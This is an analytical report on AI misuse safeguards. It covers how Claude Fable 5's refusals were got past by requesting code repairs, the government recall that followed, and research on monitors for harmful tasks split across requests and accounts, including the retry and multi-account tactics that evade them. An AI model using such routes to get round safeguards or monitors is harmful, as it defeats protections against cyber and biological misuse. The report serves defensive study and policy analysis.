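The strong systems are also uneven, and they tend to be weaker where attackers are hard to tell from honest users. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitors around GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. The jailbreaks that the UK institute reported finding in GPT-5.6 were also all in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders need much of the same help in cybersecurity, whereas fewer honest users need the things that someone who wants a biological weapon asks for.

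Robustness can also decline from one version to the next. On OpenAI's tests of the most severe biology requests, the share of safe answers from the model itself fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusals of harmless biology questions dropped sharply. A company that makes its model more helpful has to test its safeguards again, and attackers will have learned from the previous version.

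## What did the recall of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. A month later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model, but the Amazon researchers hadn't needed one. According to the most detailed public account, they made a request that programmers make every day. People who agreed on what the model had done still disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong.

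### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only selected organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

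On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials say they then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 pm on Friday 12 June, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

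Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 pm it received an order barring all foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A full shutdown seems to have been the intention. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amodei said the order meant that the model couldn't be out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

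The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control exports of emerging technologies. According to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the department had never used this power, and export lawyers doubted that the law covers a model that customers reach only over the internet.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

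### Finding a flaw by repairing it

The most detailed account of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new programs with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when they asked it to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes.

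A repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. Suppose an online cake shop's software accepts an order for minus one cake and pays the customer the price of a cake. A model asked to fix the software adds a line that rejects any order for less than one. Anyone who compares the two versions can see what was wrong with the old one, and can try the same order at every shop that hasn't updated. A test of the repair reveals the flaw even more directly, because it has to place an order for minus one cake to check that the new version rejects it, and running that test against the old version carries out the attack.

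This may explain why the two published accounts differ. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing fixes, while Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same file.

As with Anna's party, the model gives a legitimate answer and the user infers the rest, here by comparing the original file with the repaired one. Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit for facts that honest users and attackers both need. That limit applies in full here, because a programmer who receives a repair can always find out what it repaired.

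Moussouris therefore denied that this was a bypass. She called it the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and predicted that any attempt to stop it would only make the model worse at defence. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert to have read the report.

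### The same flaws in weaker models

Anthropic also argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. The company gave the same material to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, Amazon's examples gave attackers almost no extra help.

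But Amazon's examples were a poor test of what the technique could do. A publicly known flaw may have been in a model's training data, and researchers who plant a flaw may well plant one that is easy to find. Weaker models also found these flaws, but the same request might still have led Fable 5 to a flaw that only it could find.

Mowshowitz, who thought the recall absurd, nevertheless gives the best version of this objection. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worrying part is that the bear was out. He then proposes an experiment that could settle the matter:

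1. Take real software with a serious flaw that nobody has repaired yet, and that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Have people who don't know where the flaw is try to exploit the software with Fable 5, using Amazon's technique.
3. Have others try with the weaker models, and compare the results.

Anthropic's account of its own tests includes nothing like this. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, which fairly describes what Amazon found but doesn't cover everything it could have found.

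### What officials wanted

The government based its case on what the model could do without its safeguards. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In his letter, Lutnick raised the underlying fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

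Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials other models could do the same things, but did not persuade them. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, a code repair that would be harmless from GPT-5.5 is a warning when it comes from Fable 5, because Mythos's far more dangerous abilities lie behind Fable's safeguards. This position is coherent, since a failure of those safeguards matters more than it would for a weaker model. But it also requires some reason to think that a request to repair code would release those abilities, and officials have published none.

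Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* fairly criticizes the lack of a published threshold or technical finding. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, while Sacks said the company had refused to patch one. These claims are compatible, although the article says they can't both be true, because a company may well refuse to withdraw a product over a problem it has only heard described.

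Reports differ on what would have satisfied the government. Sacks wanted this one jailbreak fixed. Another official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Reuters reported that officials wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States. Another Axios report, quoted by Willison (2026), said one solution was to ensure that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though it noted that this might be impossible.

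Taken literally, that last condition is claim (a), that no way around the safeguard exists. Anthropic had said at launch that it could not promise this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, applying that standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a classifier against only one technique. On the same day, Anthropic repeated that full robustness was probably impossible. So either officials never insisted on unbreakable safeguards or they dropped that demand within three weeks.

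Other motives make it hard to tell which. Albergotti reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says they didn't raise this when discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. A source in an Axios passage quoted by Willison thought a change of attitude by the company might be enough.

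The recall is therefore weak evidence of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak that looks more worrying than Amazon's. The UK AI Security Institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, but nobody recalled the model over it.

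### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of its safeguards depends on the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. If all cybersecurity requests were ranked from most innocent to most dangerous, the classifiers would start blocking some way before the dangerous ones. Anthropic set this point much earlier for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

The margin also makes small jailbreaks less useful. A trick that makes a request look slightly more innocent may get it past the point where blocking starts, but requests just past that point are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It considers narrow harmful jailbreaks, which reach one dangerous behaviour, more serious, and universal ones the most serious. It classed everything people had reported for Fable 5 by the end of June, including Amazon's technique, as minor.

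Amazon's technique suggests that requests don't line up in order of danger, so this picture may not work well. In the guidance that Anthropic published after the model's return, repairing simple or known flaws is benign, and the classifiers aren't meant to block it. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, which they partly block. Developing an exploit is high-risk dual use, which they are meant to block until Anthropic has a better way to check who is asking. But a user can start with a benign repair and get most of the way to an exploit by comparing two files and writing a test.

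The boundary for finding flaws is especially hard to enforce. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. But a filter can't detect this from a request, because the flaws are unknown until a model has analyzed the code. The boundary also shifts whenever another company releases a better model.

### A new classifier and its price

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide some information in a very small share of cases, but not enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment of the earlier version is surprising because the Commerce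 Department had just banned exports of the model.

Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was wrong for the technique in the report, but the 99% figure covers only that technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws. The classifier detects the request and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. Someone who finds a different way to ask may not trigger the classifier. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found this kind of weakness in defences that had done well against known attacks.

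Her other prediction, that a fix would hurt defenders, has held up better. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though its announcement gives no figure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that routine debugging is what defenders do every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos.

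How much the block hurts defenders depends on what Opus 4.8 can do in Fable 5's place. They lose almost nothing on the flaws in Amazon's report, since Opus 4.8 found the same ones. That result made the bypass look harmless, but it also makes the block look nearly pointless, because an attacker can go straight to Opus 4.8. The block does more harm to programmers when the classifier mistakes their ordinary work for something else, on tasks where Fable 5 is much the better model. The larger benefit would come from stopping attackers who might have used the technique to find harder flaws. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect, so it isn't clear that the new classifier was worth having, except as a way of getting the model back.

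### Grading a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria. The last column shows how they apply to Amazon's technique, based on the public accounts.

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's technique |
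|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nowhere, by Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | Several flaws, range unclear |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the known technique into an attack? | An ordinary request, then manual work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Very easily, since the press described it |

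The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, no matter how easy it is to find and use.

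By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique belongs at the very bottom of the scale. If it also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, it might belong near the top, largely because it is simple and public. The scale can't settle the argument between Anthropic and the government, but it shows that the argument depends on one fact, whether the technique works on such flaws, which Mowshowitz's experiment could establish.

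Who scores a jailbreak also matters. Anthropic drafted a scale on which the finding that led to the shutdown of its own model would score very low. The scale may still be sound, and Amazon, which made the finding, is helping to write it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to understate them. CNAS would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency do the scoring. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Such a process could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models before the government acted. CNAS also proposes four criteria of its own, most of which resemble Anthropic's. An exception is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or also over a long task.

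In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a shared scale was "beginning to emerge", and called on other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. Companies were still grading jailbreaks themselves, but reporting had changed more. Anthropic had opened a programme that lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to pressure from the suspension, since Anthropic kept its stricter rules for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons.

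## Can a provider detect a task split across many requests?

Anna, trying to find out where her surprise party is, might ask which of four towns have a railway station. A commuter looking for a flat might ask the same question. A filter that checks only this question can't tell them apart, because they differ only in what else they have asked and how they will use the answer.

Real fragments often differ slightly from questions asked in good faith, so a filter can do a little better than chance. In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested decomposition attacks on biology questions and measured how well safety classifiers recognise the fragments. They split up some questions that models refuse and some that models readily answer, then used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to score every fragment for danger. Their measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen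 dangerous item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

Llama Guard's AUC was 0.60 for fragments and 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the prompts from these same attacks raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89, so fragments remained harder to recognise even with that advantage.

A stateful defence judges a request together with earlier ones. Designs differ mainly in which earlier requests they use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks spread over several messages, notes that a provider can see some attacks in the history of one conversation but must link separate sessions to see others.

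### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

The simplest stateful defence rereads a user's latest requests whenever a new one arrives. It works badly if the attacker also sends many harmless requests, because a monitor that can read only the latest 30 may then be reading 30 harmless ones.

Brown and colleagues instead score each request as it arrives and keep up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones from the user's whole history. A language model uses this list to judge whether the user is pursuing something harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on a judge that can reason about how the requests fit together.

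Mixing harmless requests in with the harmful ones still raised the number of false positives for every classifier tested. In one test, only one in 1,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful. At a setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases, only 14% of the list-based monitor's flags were correct, though that was far better than the 0.3% for judging each request separately.

An AUC of 0.86 is also less impressive when attackers are rare. A monitor with that AUC might catch 78% of attackers while wrongly flagging 22% of honest users. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, it would flag about 2,200 honest people. A provider could use such a monitor to choose which accounts to review, but not to decide whom to ban.

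### Reading a conversation step by step

A sequential monitor rereads a conversation after each message and checks whether the requests so far add up to something harmful. Chen and colleagues published one in 2025, along with a large set of split tasks for testing it. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a similar moderator that warns the main model about hidden intentions. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks spread over several messages by 51.2%.

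In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi compared 17 monitor set-ups in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some transcripts contain a task that the user has split up, based on the set by Chen and colleagues. Others contain a prompt injection hidden in an email or other document. The monitors were allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

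A sequential monitor running on Google's Gemma 4 had an AUC of 0.96 for split tasks and flagged 96% of them. A monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90 and flagged 78%. Reading the history helped, but single messages already contained much of the evidence, because an agent carrying out a harmful task eventually has to do something harmful. A monitor has no such actions to judge in a chat where the user only collects facts.

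The sequential monitor did no better than chance on prompt injections, with an AUC of 0.52, because it evaluated the content of the requests. A version that evaluated the agent's actions instead scored 0.99 on injections and 0.95 on split tasks.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The sequential monitor's first flag was timely for 17% of the split tasks, compared with 33% to 50% for monitors that judged actions. Nearly all the other flags came before the first harmful step. An early flag still stops the attack, so these scores understate how much harm the monitors could prevent. But early flags can also come from preparations that never lead to harm. In one control where the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the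 action-judging monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations.

These results are better than those for the list of suspicious requests, but the tests were very different. One model wrote all the agents' messages and most of the tool outputs, so the conversations may be more uniform than real ones. The 10% limit on false positives is about 200 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers block. Most importantly, every split task stayed within one conversation. If the attacker starts a new conversation for each piece, a sequential monitor can't combine the evidence from them.

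### Finding pieces in different conversations

A provider can store requests from every conversation, but no language model could reread millions of them each time a new one arrives, so the provider first has to find the few that might be parts of the same task.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* proposes searching past requests for ones with the same goal. The system uses an encoder, a small model that turns each request into a list of numbers so that related requests get similar lists. Ordinary encoders group requests by subject, so they can miss requests that serve the same goal but cover different subjects. Someone building a robot, for example, might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The researchers therefore trained their encoder on sets of requests that came from the same task. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the closest earlier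 ones, and a language model judges them all together.

For reworded requests, the ten closest results included 65% of the task's other pieces, compared with 59% for the best general-purpose encoder. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, detected 50% of the harmful tasks with one retrieved request and 77% with five. When it judged a task harmful, it was correct about 91% of the time, though the test presumably had a much larger share of harmful tasks than real traffic does.

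Unrelated traffic hardly affected the search. When the researchers hid the pieces among 50,000 real chatbot requests, the top result still came from the right task 96% of the time. When they added five similar-looking requests with other purposes for each piece, that share fell to 77%. For harmful tasks, it fell to between 51% and 62% in the hardest version of the test, depending on the encoder. The main difficulty therefore comes from people who ask about nearly the same things for other reasons. The paper warns that the system might also combine requests from innocent users into a plan that none of them had.

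An overlapping team to the one behind the 2025 tests, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for tasks that an attacker spreads over many accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every hacking task that the attacker had split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. The new monitor works in four steps:

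1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. An encoder places the request in a cluster with similar requests from all accounts.
3. The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster.
4. When a cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

Because the last step is rare, about 99% of requests suffer almost no delay.

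With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66% of attacks while blocking something in 1.5% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. The clusters also helped catch attacks sooner, which matters because an attacker keeps every answer received before the block.

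The improvement is modest. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and a commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six testers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked also spent two months attacking successive versions of it, and the weaknesses they found led to a redesign. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak under new user names. An attacker who works hard enough to disguise the pieces can still hide some of the evidence and complete part of the task.

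In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect split tasks without account data. They trained an encoder on thousands of malicious tasks to place the pieces of each task close together and push harmless requests away. The system blocks a new request that lands close enough to any earlier one, unless the new request nearly repeats one already allowed. In their tests, it caught 77% of malicious tasks, on average at the second or third piece, with fewer than two false positives per 1,000 harmless requests.

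These harmless requests came from general collections of questions and instructions. Few of their senders would have wanted exactly what an attacker wanted, so the test didn't show what happens when many honest users ask for the same pieces of a task.

### Who receives the answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. The first groups requests that the provider can link, for example through a shared account or payment card, and the second groups requests whose answers end up with the same person or team. A stateful defence needs the second grouping to detect a split task, but it can observe only the first.

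Suppose one new account asks which towns have a hall for 80 people, and another asks which have a railway station. One person might control both accounts and combine the answers, or the first might belong to a couple planning a wedding and the second to a commuter they have never met. If the accounts, times and wording are the same in either case, the provider's records are identical, so it cannot tell from them whether the requests are connected.

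Sun and colleagues prove that no defence based on these records can distinguish the two worlds. A defence is a rule that turns records into decisions, perhaps with some randomness. Given the same records and random choices, it must make the same decisions. If it lets both requests through, Anna finds her party in the first world and nobody learns a secret in the second.

The result also covers anything the provider computes from the records, including the model's draft answers, its activations and any classifier's scores. Reading activations could help in the time-lock proof discussed earlier because the model had deciphered the hidden request. Here the model has nothing to decipher, since Anna combines the answers elsewhere.

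The provider could still block some requests at random or by type. To find the cheapest way of doing this, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal provider with unlimited computing power that always knows exactly which piece of which task a request would supply. Suppose 20 honest people, and one attacker, ask for the least requested piece of a task. If the provider can't tell them apart, it can stop the attack for certain only by blocking all 21. If it does so with a probability of 5%, it blocks one honest person on average and stops 5% of attacks. For a set of separate tasks and an attacker who tries each piece once, the general formula is:

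lowest possible rate of successful attacks = 1 − B / D

*B* is the average number of honest requests that the provider is willing to block. *D* is the number of honest requests for the least requested piece of each task, added up over all the tasks. The rate can't go below zero.

The formula assumes that honest requests and attacks both come from accounts the provider doesn't recognise. If honest users return to the same accounts and the attacker always uses new ones, the provider can block requests for sensitive pieces from new accounts. In the most favourable case Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests for the same pieces.

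However, this advantage disappears if the attacker can try again. A blocked attacker knows the attempt failed, but the provider can't tell whether it blocked an attacker or an honest newcomer. In the same favourable case, with at most 1% of honest requests blocked, the attack success rate rose from zero with one attempt per piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

### A test with matched harmless requests

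Sun and colleagues then tested actual monitors. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity and kept those that met several conditions. Two commercial models had to refuse the whole task, and the attacker's own open-weight model, which doesn't refuse requests, had to fail at it alone. The guarded model had to answer each piece when asked for it separately, and the combined pieces had to pass automatic tests.

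They also collected requests for the same pieces in harmless settings, and checked that the answers passed the same tests. They found enough of these for 91 tasks, with 365 pieces and 11,393 matched harmless requests in total. They rotated which request counted as the attacker's and which belonged to honest users, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising a style of wording.

For these tasks, *D* is 1,998, so stopping every attack would require blocking 17.5% of the matched harmless requests. If it could block at most 1% of those requests, an ideal provider that protected every task equally could stop only about 6% of attacks.

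The monitors could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows results for attackers who tried each piece once. The clustering monitor follows the design of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, and the running summary adapts the 2025 sequential monitor.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
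| Filter based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Safety classifier reading one request | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Judge with descriptions of the tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Running record of what users have obtained | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
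| Exact knowledge of which piece each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% |

Only the running summary stopped any attacks while staying within the limits, and it stopped about one in 40. A real provider couldn't use the last defence in the table, because it relied on the researchers' own key to the tasks. That defence stopped every attack but also blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. A defence that also knew who would combine the answers could stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

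Five of the eight monitors could distinguish requests for the pieces of a split task from ordinary traffic, with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. But their AUC was close to 0.5, or chance, at distinguishing the original attack requests from matched harmless ones, once the researchers had removed a stock phrase that gave the harmless ones away. A better language model would improve the first figure, which is already high, but do little for the second. TwinGate was worse than most at recognising relevant requests, so its failure to separate attacks from harmless requests may partly reflect unfamiliar material.

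The results were no better on 11 more families of tasks not used in training. The running summary let only 2.5% of those attacks succeed but blocked 65% of the matched harmless requests. When harmless requests for the same pieces were common, every monitor that stayed within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. When each piece had only one harmless counterpart, the best monitor within the limits let through 40% on the first attempt and 84% after five.

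These results depend on how many honest requests a provider is willing to block. A limit of 1% on matched requests is strict, because such requests may be a tiny share of traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for something that also occurs in a dangerous task. Blocking 65% of those, plus the 0.075% of unrelated requests that the running summary also blocked, would affect 0.14% of all traffic. Anthropic has accepted block rates of that order. But the blocks would repeatedly fall on the same few professions, and determined attackers could still retry.

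The experiment also strongly favors attackers by assuming they can always get a new account that the provider can't link to their old ones. Real attackers are often less careful. Anthropic linked several free accounts to the Iranian malware developer, and it found and banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there are no public data on how often people secretly combine answers or how reliably providers can link accounts. Their tasks are synthetic and cover only programming. The proof applies more widely, but it concerns attackers whose records look the same as those of honest users, and monitors can still catch attackers whose records differ.

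### Evidence from outside the request log

To stop careful attackers, a provider needs information from outside the requests or a way to make repeated attempts harder. Sun and colleagues list options including reliable links between accounts, payment, rate limits and restricted permission for certain work. They note that all of these reduce access and that attackers may still find ways around them.

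**Verified identity.** If the provider checks the identity documents of every account holder, one attacker can no longer pose as 20 strangers. Laws against money laundering already require banks to identify their customers, and Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could use similar checks to find out who is behind an account. This would make the list of suspicious requests much more useful, because that design depends on tracing all of a user's requests to one identity.

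Identity checks don't show who receives the answers. Ten colleagues who split a task and use their own genuine documents still appear as ten separate users, so the checks work better against a lone attacker than against a state agency. Criminals can also use someone else's verified account, as some already do with stolen API keys.

Identity checks seriously threaten privacy because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Hackers and governments would have strong reasons to seek a database that stores those conversations with passport details. People without accepted documents would lose access, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous might stop asking questions. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce the risk, since in principle they let someone prove that they are a distinct, verified person without revealing their name. But if they also prevent the provider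 from linking a person's accounts, that person could again split a task across accounts without being detected.

A fee, deposit or waiting period makes new accounts harder to get. It also slows attackers who learn which requests get through, because that takes many attempts. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who adapted this way succeeded 99% of the time in the typical case, compared with 47% for one who never changed approach. If each block cost the attacker a $20 account and a task involved 50 blocks, the total would be $1,000. That might deter a bored teenager, but not an intelligence service. The $20 fee could also shut out legitimate users, such as students and people in poorer countries.

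A provider can limit certain kinds of help to users it has vetted, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their trusted-access programmes. In the terms of the proof, vetting means that honest users' requests no longer look the same as the attacker's. The provider doesn't need to monitor everyone else, but vetted users have to disclose their employer and purpose. Vetting also favours people at established institutions over independent researchers, small companies and amateurs. It covers only the pieces of a task that the provider has thought to restrict, and the provider can't sensibly require it for pieces as ordinary as railway stations and village halls.

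The provider can also restrict an agent's tools or require its work to run on the provider's own machines. The provider can then see the pieces being put together, unless the user takes them elsewhere.

All stateful defences also require the provider to keep records. If it deletes requests after 30 days, an attacker can wait 31 days between pieces. Longer storage closes this gap but exposes every user's history for longer, including the great majority who never attempt anything harmful. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists privacy, consent, retention and access to the records among the problems that anyone deploying such a search must solve.

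### Tasks spread over several companies

Each company would have only part of the record even if it knew everything about its own users. Anna could ask one company's model about halls and another's about railway stations, much as the Chinese dating-app studio divided up its work.

Companies could share data to close this gap. The least intrusive version would be a list of payment cards, network addresses and other details from accounts they have banned. This would help against an attacker who is banned by one company and moves to the next, but not against one whose requests never looked suspicious enough for a ban. To find that second attacker, the companies would have to compare ordinary users' requests, which means giving competitors or some central body access to millions of private conversations. Combining the requests would also bring in more innocent people who ask for the same pieces.

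Sharing also makes mistakes more serious. If one provider wrongly bans a toxicologist, they can currently go to another. If all the providers relied on the same list, a single false positive could cut them off from every leading model at once, so the list would need an appeals process and someone with the authority to correct it. It also wouldn't cover requests the attacker sends to smaller companies that don't take part, or to an open-weight model on their own computer.

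## Is it better to remove or withhold the dangerous capability?

Monitoring fails when an attacker's requests look just like honest ones. That would matter much less if the model had no dangerous knowledge to give, because the provider would not have to work out who was asking. Removing the capability would also make the critics' first premise, that the model can do what its safeguards forbid, false. A developer can try to keep the capability out during training, try to delete it afterwards, or leave it in place and let only vetted customers use it.

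### Leaving dangerous text out of training

A model learns most of its biology by predicting text, so the obvious way to keep it from learning something is to remove the relevant text from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with documents on dual-use biology and some without.

Another model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. The stricter of the two filters removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training set and 9% of those in a smaller, more specialised set for the end of training. The less strict filter sent the flagged documents in the smaller set to a classifier, which returned nearly half of them to the set. The classifier used less than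 1% of the computing that training required.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew using the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Someone who always picks the longest of the four options scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models on a version that shows one possible answer at a time, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

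The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on text about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one such safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the Proxy and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. But Kaunismaa and colleagues got useful training data cheaply by asking a guarded model harmless questions, so this obstacle may shrink.

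The filter didn't help when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models performed well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

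### Is the resistance real?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged how researchers measure resistance to fine-tuning. Models with different parameters can give exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds. The number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs may therefore depend on which version the developer happened to release.

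They attacked the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* with 293 updates. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, on the questions used in the attack and on held-out questions.

| Model | Attack questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent version | 69.3% | 54.0% |
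| Unfiltered, slower equivalent version | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The equivalent version of the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the attack questions and closed more than half of the gap on the other questions. The last row shows that a model can also appear resistant when nobody has removed anything from it.

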